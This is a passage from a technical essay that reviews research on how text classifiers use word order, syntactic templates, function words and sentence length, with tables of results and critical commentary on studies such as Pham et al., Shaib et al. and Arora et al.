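This would achieve nothing if the model then simply averaged the results, since the sum of the word vectors and the sum of the position vectors both stay the same under reordering. It works because the attention layers use products of these vectors to decide how much each token draws on every other. "Savings" in fourth place, just after "from", can then have a different effect from "savings" in sixth place. Without position embeddings, as Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, such models resemble very large bags of words. (Models that read from left to right get some information about order from the reading direction itself.)

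### Shuffling the training data

Shen and colleagues tested how much word order contributes by shuffling the words of every sentence in three training sets and leaving the test sentences unchanged. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and so can learn from order, to assign Yahoo posts to ten topics, decide whether Yelp reviews were favourable, and label the sentence pairs of SNLI. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

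| Training sentences | Yahoo topics | Yelp reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| original order | 72.78 | 95.11 | 78.02 |
| shuffled | 72.89 | 93.49 | 77.68 |

The small gain on Yahoo is presumably noise. On Yelp, a loss of 1.6 points means about a third more errors. One review that the shuffled model got wrong uses mostly favourable words. It praises the friendly staff, but calls the food "just okay, not great" and wonders why everyone likes the place.

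The SNLI result is more surprising, because whether a hypothesis follows from a premise can depend on who did what to whom. A loss of 0.3 points suggests that few test pairs depend on this. The shuffled model was also tested on sentences unlike those it had trained on, and this mismatch may have caused some of the loss, so word order may have contributed less than 0.3 points.

On Yelp, the benefit of word order seems to come mostly from short phrases such as "not great" rather than from the structure of whole sentences. Plain averaging scored 93.59 per cent, almost the same as the shuffled LSTM, while hierarchical pooling scored 95.81. Adding bigrams to fastText, which also averages word vectors, raised accuracy from 93.8 to 95.7 per cent on Yelp, but only from 72.0 to 72.3 on Yahoo.

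Shen and colleagues also suspect that order matters more in short texts, which give a classifier fewer words to go on. That would be a problem for chatbots, since their users tend to write short messages. Averaging was 2.8 to 4.2 points behind a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words, on film-review sentences of about 20 words. But the gap was only 1.4 points on TREC, a set of questions that average 10 words and fall into six types. TREC is the closest of these datasets to an intent classifier's task. The short-text datasets were also much smaller than the long-text ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of the amount of training data.

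### Shuffling the test

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on normal sentences and tested them on shuffled ones. They used six two-way tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For each model, they kept only the examples that it classified correctly, with equal numbers of each label, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. If a task had two inputs, they left the other one intact.

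The models started at 100 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Pham and colleagues therefore convert the accuracy p after shuffling into a sensitivity score

s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

which is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if it reduces the model to guessing. They also tried swapping just two nouns, which leaves the sentence grammatical but often changes its meaning.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy, words shuffled | Accuracy, two nouns swapped | Sensitivity to shuffling |
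|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 71.8 | 0.99 |
| RTE | does the hypothesis follow? | 75.7 | 85.9 | 0.49 |
| QQP | do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2 | 86.9 | 0.34 |
| MRPC | are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9 | 96.5 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | is the film review favourable? | 84.0 | 97.8 | 0.32 |
| QNLI | does the text answer the question? | 89.4 | 94.3 | 0.21 |

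On five of the six tasks, between 75 and 90 per cent of the correct predictions stayed correct after shuffling. Half would have stayed correct if the models were guessing, so the effect is less dramatic than it sounds. Shuffling removed about half of the models' advantage over guessing on RTE, and about a fifth on QNLI. CoLA is the exception because shuffled sentences are nearly always ungrammatical, and the models correctly labelled almost all of them unacceptable.

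Single words explain much of the remaining insensitivity to word order. Pham and colleagues took film reviews that RoBERTa still classified correctly after their words were shuffled, used an attribution method to find the most important word in each, and looked it up in a list of favourable and unfavourable words. All the reviews whose most important word was favourable were themselves favourable, and 94.4 per cent of those whose most important word was unfavourable were unfavourable.

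On QNLI, the model seems to look for words that the question and the text share. The researchers found 15 attention heads, out of 144, that link similar words across the two inputs wherever they occur. Switching those off reduced accuracy from 100 to 75.5 per cent, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0.

Pham and colleagues argue that a system that truly understood language would reject shuffled sentences or do no better than chance on them. This seems too strict for film reviews. A person who reads "thrilling" in a shuffled review would also guess that the reviewer liked the film, and swapping two nouns rarely turns praise into a complaint. The failures on QQP are harder to excuse. One question asks how smoking marijuana can give you lung cancer. With the nouns swapped, it asks how smoking cancer can give you lung marijuana. QQP models often label a question and this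 kind of scrambled copy as duplicates.

### Weak models or easy tests?

Pham's models were trained only on text with normal word order, so the result doesn't show whether they had learned much about order and didn't use it, or had never needed it. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on normal sentences.

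A model pretrained on text with shuffled words scored only 3.3 points lower on average than one pretrained on the original text. Even on PAWS, a paraphrase test in which the two sentences share most of their words but may arrange them differently, its accuracy was 89.7 per cent, compared with 94.5 for the model pretrained on the original text. A model without position embeddings scored 57.2, about the same as a model with no pretraining.

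There are two possible explanations. Either the tasks don't need word order, or the model learned what it needed during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data as well to find out, and both turned out to be partly right. Accuracy hardly fell on QQP and QNLI, but fell considerably on CoLA, RTE and PAWS. (PAWS may have a spurious cue of its own, in how far apart the swapped words are.)

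Pretraining on shuffled text did weaken the model in a way that most of these tests don't show. When a distracting noun stood between a verb and its subject, the normal model chose correctly between the verb's singular and plural forms 91 per cent of the time. The model pretrained on shuffled text was right 59 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing.

Ravishankar and colleagues replied that the shuffled text still contained information about order, for three reasons:

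- RoBERTa splits many words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled before the split. The pieces of a word therefore stayed together in the right order, which was enough to teach the model that neighbouring positions belong together.
- A short sentence has few possible arrangements, so some words that were neighbours in the original end up as neighbours again by chance.
- Short sentences tend to contain different words from long ones, so even text shuffled after the split lets the model learn a little about where words stand in relation to the end of the sentence.

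They then trained a simple classifier on the vectors of two words to predict which came first in a normal sentence. It was right about 80 to 82 per cent of the time with the normal model's vectors, 65 to 72 per cent with the shuffled model's, and no better than chance with those from a model without position embeddings. This shows that information about position reaches the last layer, though a model could pass it on without having learned anything about English sentences.

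Their stronger argument comes from harder tests. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", the reader has to work out who "he" is. Both names fit either role, so only word order shows who was explaining. On a set of such sentences, pretraining on normal text gave 73.5 per cent and pretraining on shuffled text gave 62.9. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test, the scores were 73.5 and 61.1. Fine-tuning on normal sentences did not make up the difference. ReCoRD was filtered to remove examples that simple cues could solve, which supports the view that many GLUE tasks can be solved with such cues.

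Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, offer an explanation for the differences between tasks. Order is often redundant, because the words themselves reveal how they belong together. "Sam throws the rock" is easy to restore from its scrambled words, since rocks don't throw people, but "Sam beats John" could equally well be "John beats Sam". A model trained to unscramble sentences got 94.8 per cent of the first kind right and 50.6 per cent of the second. For a sentence s and a scrambled version t, they measure the redundancy as

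pmi(s; t) = log₂( q(s|t) / p(s) )

where q(s|t) is the probability that the unscrambling model gives to the original sentence, and p(s) is its probability under a language model that has no scrambled version to go on. A high value means that the words nearly determine the order.

Across seven tasks, RoBERTa was more likely to keep its prediction after scrambling when word order was more redundant, meaning easier to recover from the scrambled text. The evidence for the average effect is not conclusive, since the reported interval (−0.09 to 3.67) just includes zero, but the tasks clearly differ. Redundancy made almost no difference for film reviews and paraphrases, where predictions mostly stayed the same anyway. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, and COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two alternatives, predictions changed quickly as the order became harder to recover.

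*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that random reordering lowered performance on nearly all GLUE tasks, but that the drop was small or absent when a language model first guessed the original order. According to *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022), word order is usually redundant with word meanings, but without a strict order nobody could express an unusual meaning such as "the bone chewed the dog".

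Sinha and colleagues give a good reason not to find this reassuring. A model that reconstructs the order from the words finds the most likely order, but the actual order is what matters. A bank's customers may move money from checking to savings much more often than from savings to checking, but the bank still needs to handle both requests correctly.

The tests seem to be the larger part of the problem. Pham and colleagues gave RoBERTa extra training in detecting sentences with two swapped words. Its sensitivity to shuffling then rose by at least half on every task, for example from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE. But its average accuracy on the original tests rose by only 1 point on RTE and changed by less than 0.3 points on the other four tasks, so scores on these tests don't depend much on word order.

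Pretrained models are also sensitive to word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that, in every language tested, fully scrambling the words reduced two multilingual relatives of BERT to almost zero accuracy at predicting hidden words. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly different language models represent the same sentences. The similarity was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when it received scrambled words. In the first layer, though, similarity was nearly as high for scrambled sentences as for intact ones, so the models seem to start from which words are present and use their order in later layers. A classifier built on such a model can therefore use word order, but whether it does depends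 largely on the labelled examples.

### When a sentence pattern stands for a subject

Large language models can also depend too much on the form of a sentence. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites an evaluation in which paraphrasing the task instructions changed which models ranked higher. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies one way this could happen.

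They define a syntactic template as a frequent sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A domain is a subject area, such as geography. A template τ is spuriously predictive in a domain d if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole, so that P(τ|d) is much larger than P(τ). By Bayes' rule,

P(d|τ) / P(d) = P(τ|d) / P(τ)

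so seeing the template raises the probability of the domain by the same factor. If a tenth of all questions have the template but half of the geography questions do, the factor is 5. In the paper's most striking example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same sequence of parts of speech.

To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained the models on facts from Wikipedia. Each fact was a pair, such as Paris and France, and belonged to one of 17 types of relation, such as country, occupation or genre. Each type had its own template, worded vaguely so that no single word would reveal the subject. A country fact, for example, read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental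 association with France".

At test time, the model had to supply the second half of the pair. Shaib and colleagues used the exact training wording and four variations, and put each fact in either its own template or one from another domain. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with the fact's own template first, then accuracy with the template from another domain.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
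|---|---|---|---|
| as in training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

With the training wording, accuracy fell by 0.41 to 0.54 when the template came from another domain, and the drop was no smaller for larger models. Substituting antonyms barely reduced accuracy as long as the template stayed the same. The models evidently relied more on the template than on the meaning of the sentence.

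But wording as vague as "Paris has a fundamental association with" doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country, a continent or something else. The template is the best evidence of the intended relation, so even a model that understood every word would do worse with a template borrowed from another relation. The experiment shows that models readily learn to rely on a template when the words are ambiguous, but it is weaker evidence that they would prefer the template to words with a clear meaning.

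The row with random words also limits the conclusion, because accuracy never exceeded 0.27 even though these prompts keep the template. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough, the models should have done well on them. High accuracy apparently required something close to the familiar phrasing, and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" looks more like an exception than a typical case.

### Templates in models already in use

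Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in finished models, using parts of FlanV2. This training collection was made by inserting examples from many datasets into a fixed set of templates, much as a developer might write every status request as "Where is my …?" and every cancellation as "Cancel my …".

They couldn't know exactly which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they inferred it from the model's answers. If the model answered an example correctly with a template, they counted that template as in-domain for that example; otherwise, they counted it as cross-domain. They then tested variations of both. The table shows accuracy with synonyms on two tasks, tweet sentiment (Sentiment140) and natural language inference (e-SNLI).

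| Model | Sentiment, in-domain | Sentiment, cross-domain | Inference, in-domain | Inference, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Three of the four models do much worse across domains, but the procedure would produce some of this drop anyway. The cross-domain templates are by definition ones the model has just failed on, and replacing a few words with synonyms changes them little. A model that failed for any other reason, such as awkward wording, would probably fail again. The sentiment samples may also be very small, since all of Llama's in-domain scores on that task are multiples of a sixth.

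Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They found that templates from another domain could affect whether a model refused a harmful request. The controlled training is the best evidence that a template can become a shortcut, but it is much less certain how important such shortcuts are in widely used models.

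### Both failures in one model

A very simple classifier can use word order both too little and too much. Suppose a shop has three intents, and the developer writes every status request as "Where is my …?", every cancellation as "Cancel my …" and every return as "Return my …". A linear classifier trained on the single words and bigrams in these examples relies too much on order because it learns a large weight for the bigram "where is", which pushes "Where is the cancel button?" towards "order status".

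The same classifier can't distinguish "I want to cancel, not return" from "I want to return, not cancel". Bigrams such as "to cancel" and "not return" would separate them, but they never occurred in training, so their weights are still zero. The prediction therefore depends only on the single words, which are the same in both sentences. The classifier uses word order only where it helped predict the labels in the training data.

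Large models can be just as selective in their use of word order. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had language models write out their reasoning on a problem, shuffled all the words of that reasoning, and asked for the final answer. OLMo-3.1's accuracy barely changed on competition mathematics, from 78.0 to 77.7 per cent, but on programming problems it fell from 55.9 to 0.3 per cent, below the 7.6 per cent it achieved with no reasoning at all. A model can find a numerical answer in shuffled words, but can't easily reassemble a program from them. This task is very different from intent classification, and it is reasonable for a model to need a program's words in order, but the results show how much one model's sensitivity to word order can vary.

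None of these studies tested a single classifier for both failures, and a shuffling test alone could mislead a developer. A classifier that relies on the template "Where is my …?" will change many of its answers when someone shuffles the words, so it will get a high sensitivity score from Pham and colleagues' formula. The score can't distinguish it from a classifier that uses word order to identify what the customer wants.

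## What do prepositions and other frequent words contribute?

Function words such as "to", "from" and "not" show how the other words in a sentence fit together. An averaged embedding ignores word order, but it still gives each of them as much weight as a content word such as "cancel". There are few function words, but they occur constantly. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) lists 116 in English, including articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs such as "would". The list leaves out pronouns, but the examples below include them.

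### Shared grammar in an average

"Can I cancel the order for my kettle from Monday" has ten tokens, not counting the question mark. Six of them ("can", "I", "the", "for", "my" and "from") are function words, so they carry 60% of the weight in a plain average. "Can I track the parcel for my sister from Leeds" contains the same six function words.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two vectors are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose every word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The two questions then have a similarity of 0.60, entirely because of their grammar. "Cancel kettle order" has the same intent as the first question, but its similarity to that question is only 0.55.

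Real word vectors may make this worse. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017) observe in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings* that training tends to give frequent words large vectors, which pull the average in directions that have little to do with meaning.

### Stop words, TF-IDF and smooth inverse frequency

The crudest way to handle frequent words is a stop-word list, like the one in the bank's call router. It gives each word a weight of 0 or 1, and someone has to decide in advance which words don't matter.

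TF-IDF calculates the weights from the data, but they depend on the version of the formula. *Evaluation of Unsupervised Compositional Representations* (2018) uses log(N / (1 + n)), where N is the number of sentences and n is the number that contain the word, so a word in every sentence has a weight of about zero. The version from the first section adds 1 to the logarithm, so the same word has a weight of 1.

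Both versions have a problem with small intent datasets, where the word that names an intent can occur more often than a preposition. In the shop's 200 utterances, "cancel" occurs in 60 and has a weight of 2.19. If "for" occurred in 40, its weight would be 2.59.

Smooth inverse frequency (SIF), which Arora and colleagues introduced, gives a word w the weight

a / (a + p(w))

where p(w) is the word's share of all the tokens in a large body of text, and a is a small constant. With a = 0.0003, a word with p = 0.025 gets a weight of 0.012, and a word with p = 0.00001 gets 0.97. If these are the frequencies of the function words and content words in the example, the function words' share of the total weight falls from 60 per cent to about 2.

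| Compared with "Can I cancel the order for my kettle from Monday" | Plain average | SIF weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I track the parcel for my sister from Leeds" | 0.60 | 0.0002 |
| "Cancel kettle order" | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The frequencies should come from general text. Arora and colleagues got almost the same performance with frequencies from Wikipedia, political blogs and two other collections. If the shop instead used its own utterances, with about 1,200 tokens, "cancel" would have a frequency of 0.05 and a weight of 0.006, while a word that occurred only once would have a weight of 0.26, more than forty times as much.

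Arora and colleagues derive the formula from a model of how people write. The probability of a word w in a sentence about topic c is

p(w | c) = α p(w) + (1 − α) exp(c · v_w) / Z

where v_w is the word's vector and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With probability α, the writer picks a word by its overall frequency, whatever the topic, and otherwise picks one that suits the topic. A frequent word is therefore weak evidence of the topic, and the best estimate of c is roughly the SIF-weighted sum of the word vectors, with a = (1 − α) / (αZ).

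*A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings* (Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov, 2019) shows that this justification doesn't hold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the values of *a* that work best imply an α above 0.9999999, so the imagined writer would ignore the topic when choosing practically every word.

The method also has a second step, which complicates the comparison with simpler averages. After weighting, it finds the direction that the sentence vectors have most in common and removes that component from each. In one dataset, the words closest to this direction included "just", "when", "up" and "but". On tests that compare similarity scores with human ratings, weighting alone improved GloVe averages by about 5 per cent, removing the common component alone improved them by 10 per cent, and doing both improved them by 13 per cent.

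In their main comparison, Arora and colleagues applied the second step only to their own method, SIF. When Karipbayeva and colleagues also applied it to the plain average, SIF's lead shrank but remained statistically significant. TF-IDF may be just as good as SIF. Arora and colleagues found SIF with both steps better on most groups of tests, but *Improving a tf-idf weighted document vector embedding* (2019) found SIF weights slightly but consistently worse than inverse document frequency.

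These tests mostly measure similarity, whereas an intent classifier learns from labels. Arora and colleagues found a smaller advantage on tasks with labels, possibly because a trained classifier can learn to ignore the common components. This works only if no preposition happens to correlate with one intent in the training data.

### Entropy embeddings for a university chatbot

Perevalov, Kurushin and colleagues (2019), in *Question Embeddings Based on Shannon Entropy*, tried another weighting on an intent classifier for a university in Perm, Russia. They collected 7,300 questions from students and applicants and labelled 1,300 of them with six classes, such as documents, hostels and exam scores. For each word j in question i they calculated

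e = −p · log₂ p

where p is the word's share of the tokens in that question. A word that doesn't occur in the question gets −0.0001. The list of a word's values across all the questions, which they compressed to 200 numbers, is its vector, and the average of the word vectors represents a question.

With logistic regression and five-fold cross-validation (five rounds, each with a different fifth of the data used for testing), the entropy embeddings had an average F1 score of 0.74. TF-IDF scored 0.72, averaged word2vec vectors 0.67 and averaged fastText vectors 0.63. On film reviews, the entropy embeddings and TF-IDF both scored 0.90.

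The result provides little evidence about function words, because the researchers deleted stop words beforehand. The formula wouldn't remove them anyway. A word that occurs once in a five-word question gets a value of 0.46 and one that occurs once in a ten-word question gets 0.33, however common either word is elsewhere. So the value reflects the length of the question more than the rarity of the word. The lead over TF-IDF is also small for a dataset of 1,300 questions. The larger lead over word2vec and fastText fits the researchers' explanation that those methods need more data.

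### When a small word decides the intent

"Turn the light on" and "turn the light off" are opposite commands, but a stop list that contains "the", "on" and "off" reduces both to "turn light", so no classifier can tell them apart. Removing stop words can also reduce "check in" and "check out" to "check", and "Do not cancel my order" to "cancel order".

SIF weighting keeps the difference but makes it very small. With the same simplified vectors and frequencies as before, the similarity between the two requests about the light rises from 0.75 to 0.9999. A classifier could still separate them, but it would need weights about 80 times as large to get the same effect from "on" and "off", and most training methods penalise large weights. In practice "off" is rarer than "on" and would keep more of its SIF weight, so this example is close to the worst case.

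Arora and colleagues' SIF method reached 82.2 per cent accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences, while the better of two LSTMs reached 89.2 per cent. They suspect that SIF did worse partly because it greatly reduces the weight of "not", and suggest designing or learning weights for the task.

With a transformer, the developer can leave frequent words in the input and reduce their weight only in the final average, when the vector for "turn" may already contain information from "off". *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) reviews such weightings and reports that even removing some words completely can improve results. Removal still isn't safe for every intent, because it depends on the vector for "turn" containing the right information.

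### Why "on" and "off" have similar vectors

Keeping "on" and "off" at full weight helps only if their vectors differ enough. The vectors may be too similar because they are learned from context, and both words follow "turn the light". "Cancel" and "confirm" share contexts in the same way, as do "to" and "from" in "flight to Boston" and "flight from Boston".

Researchers have mostly studied this problem with content words. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that the words closest to "small" in GloVe include "tiny" and "little", but also "large" and "big". *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) trained vectors to keep antonyms apart. These vectors separated antonyms from synonyms among adjectives, nouns and verbs with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76, where 1 is a perfect ranking.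 That was significantly better than standard vectors.

According to *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020), however, standard vectors do contain information that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms, and a further network can extract it. None of these measurements covers prepositions, so applying them to "on" and "off" is an inference from the contexts the two words share.

Counter-fitting, from the 2016 paper with the "east" and "west" examples, adjusts trained word vectors by pushing opposites apart and pulling synonyms together. It needs a ready-made list of such pairs, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out. A list of prepositions would be short, but whether two of them are opposites depends on the verb. Checking in is the opposite of checking out, but filling in a form means the same as filling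 it out. One fixed vector for "in" and one for "out" can't represent both relationships.

Encoders trained specifically for intents also have trouble with negation. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) compared an utterance with its negation and with another utterance that only implied the same intent. The encoders often placed the negation closer to the original. In the shop's case, such an encoder would place "Don't cancel my order" closer to "Cancel my order" than it would place "I found the same kettle cheaper elsewhere", although the customer who wrote about the kettle may well want to cancel.

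### Discourse markers as evidence and as cues

Words such as "but", "because" and "instead" connect two parts of a sentence. In *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?*, Li, Allein and colleagues (2023) tested nine ways of turning a sentence into a vector, some in several versions, and used the same simple classifier, logistic regression, with each. The table gives error rates in per cent for sentences that contain such words. In the last task, the classifier decides whether the two clauses of a sentence have been swapped, and guessing would be wrong half the time.

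| Sentence vector | Film reviews (MR) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Product reviews | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain average of GloVe vectors | 23 | 20 | 21 | 47 |
| SIF average, a = 0.0003 | 44 | 40 | 31 | 50 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 16 | 11 | 12 | 29 |

SIF roughly doubled the plain average's errors on film reviews. The loss of function words can't fully explain this. SIF's error rate of 40 per cent on the 1,245 SST-2 sentences with connectives means about 500 errors, whereas Arora and colleagues' accuracy of 82.2 per cent means only about 320 in the entire test set of 1,821. The two set-ups must also differ in some other way, perhaps in the word vectors or in how the classifier handles the much shorter vectors that SIF produces.

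The researchers then replaced each connective with a placeholder. Errors increased overall, most of all for "though" and "instead". The increase was about the same for methods that ignore word order as for those that use it. An average can't work out which clauses "instead" connects, so any benefit must come from the presence of the word itself. Li and colleagues suspect a spurious correlation, and report that 58 per cent of SST-2 reviews with "instead" are negative and only 20 per cent positive. (It is unclear what happened to the other 22 per cent, since SST-2 has only two labels.)

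The link between "instead" and negative reviews may not be entirely spurious. Reviewers often use the word to say that a film failed to deliver what they had hoped for, so it is some evidence of disappointment. But a classifier that relied on it would misread "I expected to be bored and instead I loved it" as negative.

In a further test, they replaced "because" with "also", "then" or "but". Errors rose with every replacement, most with "but". The increase was larger for methods that use word order, which had apparently learned something about the relation a connective expresses. The connectives that caused the most errors also varied by task. Words such as "but" were associated with more errors in sentiment classification and fewer in paraphrase detection, so function words that are harmless in one task may not be harmless in another.

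### Prepositions in flight enquiries

The closest evidence on prepositions and intents comes from the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), a collection of flight enquiries. In *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?*, Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck looked for the causes of the errors that models still made on this data. In 24.5 per cent of the intent errors, a prepositional phrase suggested the wrong intent. For example, "Capacity of the flight from Boston to Orlando" is a question about how many people the plane holds, but "of the flight from Boston to Orlando" suggests that the customer wants to find a flight.

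This looks like a spurious cue, and the imbalance in the data would encourage a classifier to rely on it. Most people who name a route want a flight on it, and 640 of the 893 test enquiries in ATIS belong to "flight", one of 17 intents. A classifier that always chose "flight" would be right 72 per cent of the time.

Tur, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2011), in *Sentence Simplification for Spoken Language Understanding*, tried to reduce these errors with a parser. Their program finds the main verb or noun and keeps only the words that depend on it directly, so "I need to fly from London to Boston" becomes "fly from to". They deliberately keep the prepositions, because these indicate many of the intents. "How much does it cost to fly from London to Boston" becomes "cost to", which removes the route. (The remaining "to" belongs to "to fly", but a classifier that sees only the spelling can't tell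 it from the preposition.)

| Input to the classifier | Error, human transcripts (%) | Error, speech recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| full sentence | 4.25 | 7.95 |
| head words only | 16.68 | 22.17 |
| simplified sentence only | 7.27 | 8.28 |
| full and simplified sentence | 3.24 | 5.59 |

After they adapted the parser to spoken language, the combination reached 3.02 and 5.37 per cent. Errors on capacity questions fell from 9 to 4 out of 21, as one would expect if the route had been misleading the classifier. The details are uncertain because the errors listed for the individual intents add up to 52 before and 31 after, while the stated totals are 38 and 27.

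Even so, the experiment doesn't isolate the prepositions. "The flight from Boston to Orlando" also contains two cities and the word "flight", which is the name of the wrong intent. The simplified sentence does much better than the head words alone, but it also keeps words other than prepositions. And at an error rate of 4.25 per cent, a quarter of the errors is only about nine enquiries.

There is little direct evidence that a preposition by itself misleads an intent classifier. The claim is inferred from the way training rewards reliance on any frequent word that goes with a label, and from other tasks, such as SNLI, where "for" and "to" are linked to the "neutral" label. The inference seems reasonable, but developers can't use it to estimate how often the problem occurs.

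ATIS provides better evidence that prepositions are useful. In ATIS, "flights to Boston" and "flights from Boston" have the same intent but different slots, which are labelled details such as the departure city. Tur and colleagues also gave their slot-filling model the verb that each word depends on, such as "arriving" or "departing". The average F1 score for the 21 slots about departure and arrival rose from 70.0 to 84.5 per cent. A stop list that removed "to" and "from" might not affect the intent, but the system could then search for flights in the wrong direction.

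The dataset may also be too uniform to show how much prepositions matter elsewhere. In *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems*, Niu and Penn (2019) criticised its lack of variety and found that correcting its annotations reduced the errors of slot-filling models by 19.4 to 52 per cent. They didn't study intents, but wrong labels could also explain some of the apparent mistakes in a small set of errors. A more direct test of prepositions would compare "Capacity of the flight from Boston to Orlando" with "Capacity of the Boston–Orlando flight". The second phrase keeps the cities and "flight" but drops "from" and "to".

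## How does sentence length become a cue?

Longer messages contain more words of almost every kind, including function words, so a classifier can pick up the length of a message without being given a word count. With the 1s and 0s of the simplest representation from the first section, a linear classifier that gives every word the same small weight effectively counts the distinct words in a message. An average of word vectors still depends on length, even though averaging divides by the number of words.

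### The norm of an average

The norm of a vector is its size, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of the n words in a sentence, the squared norm of their average is

‖(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ‖² = (1/n²) · (Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ)

Suppose the word vectors are independent and have a mean of zero. The products in the second sum then average to zero. The first sum has n terms, so if s² is the average squared norm of a word vector, the expected squared norm of the averaged vector is s²/n. Going from 4 words to 16 divides this by four and halves the typical norm. If the classifier adds up the vectors without dividing by n, the expected squared norm is ns², and the same change in length doubles the typical norm.

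Real word vectors don't have a mean of zero. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined six sets of vectors and found a common component μ in each, with a norm between a sixth and a half of the average word's. The expected squared norm of a sentence average is then

‖μ‖² + (s² − ‖μ‖²) / n

The word2vec vectors they examined had an average norm of 2.04, and their mean vector μ had a norm of 0.69. If every word had a norm of 2.04, the norm of a sentence average would fall from about 1.18 at 4 words to 0.84 at 16, and would level off near 0.69 in longer sentences. The drop from 4 to 16 words would be 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if μ were zero. These estimates are rough because μ weights every word in the vocabulary equally, while real sentences use some words far more than others.

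The words of a sentence aren't independent either. They usually share a topic, so their vectors cancel less than random ones would. Norms also differ from word to word. According to *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022), a word's squared norm reflects how much the word reveals about the words around it. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) compares the names of the months and finds that more frequent names have larger norms. The exception is "may", which is the most frequent but has the smallest norm, because it is also a verb and its many different contexts pull its vector in different directions. A short message made up of vague words could therefore have a smaller norm than a longer, more specific one.

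Scaling every sentence vector to a norm of 1 doesn't remove all the information about length, because the average of a sentence's word vectors points closer to the direction of μ as the sentence gets longer. With the word2vec figures, the cosine similarity between the average and μ rises from about 0.58 at 4 words to 0.82 at 16. Subtracting μ from every word vector first, as Mu and Viswanath do for other reasons, would remove this effect too, at least under the simplified assumptions.

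In the linear intent classifier from the first section, the score for each intent k moves towards b_k + w_k·μ as messages get longer, and this value doesn't depend on what the customer wrote. The classifier therefore tends to assign long messages to the intent with the highest value, unless their words consistently favor another one.

### Recovering length from sentence vectors

*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi et al., 2016) tested whether a network could predict a sentence's length from its vector alone. The data were 200,000 Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words, divided into eight groups by length. Always choosing the most common group would be right 20.1 per cent of the time. The network chose the right group 45 to 65 per cent of the time with averaged word vectors, depending on the vectors' size, and 82 to 87 per cent of the time with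 vectors from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input.

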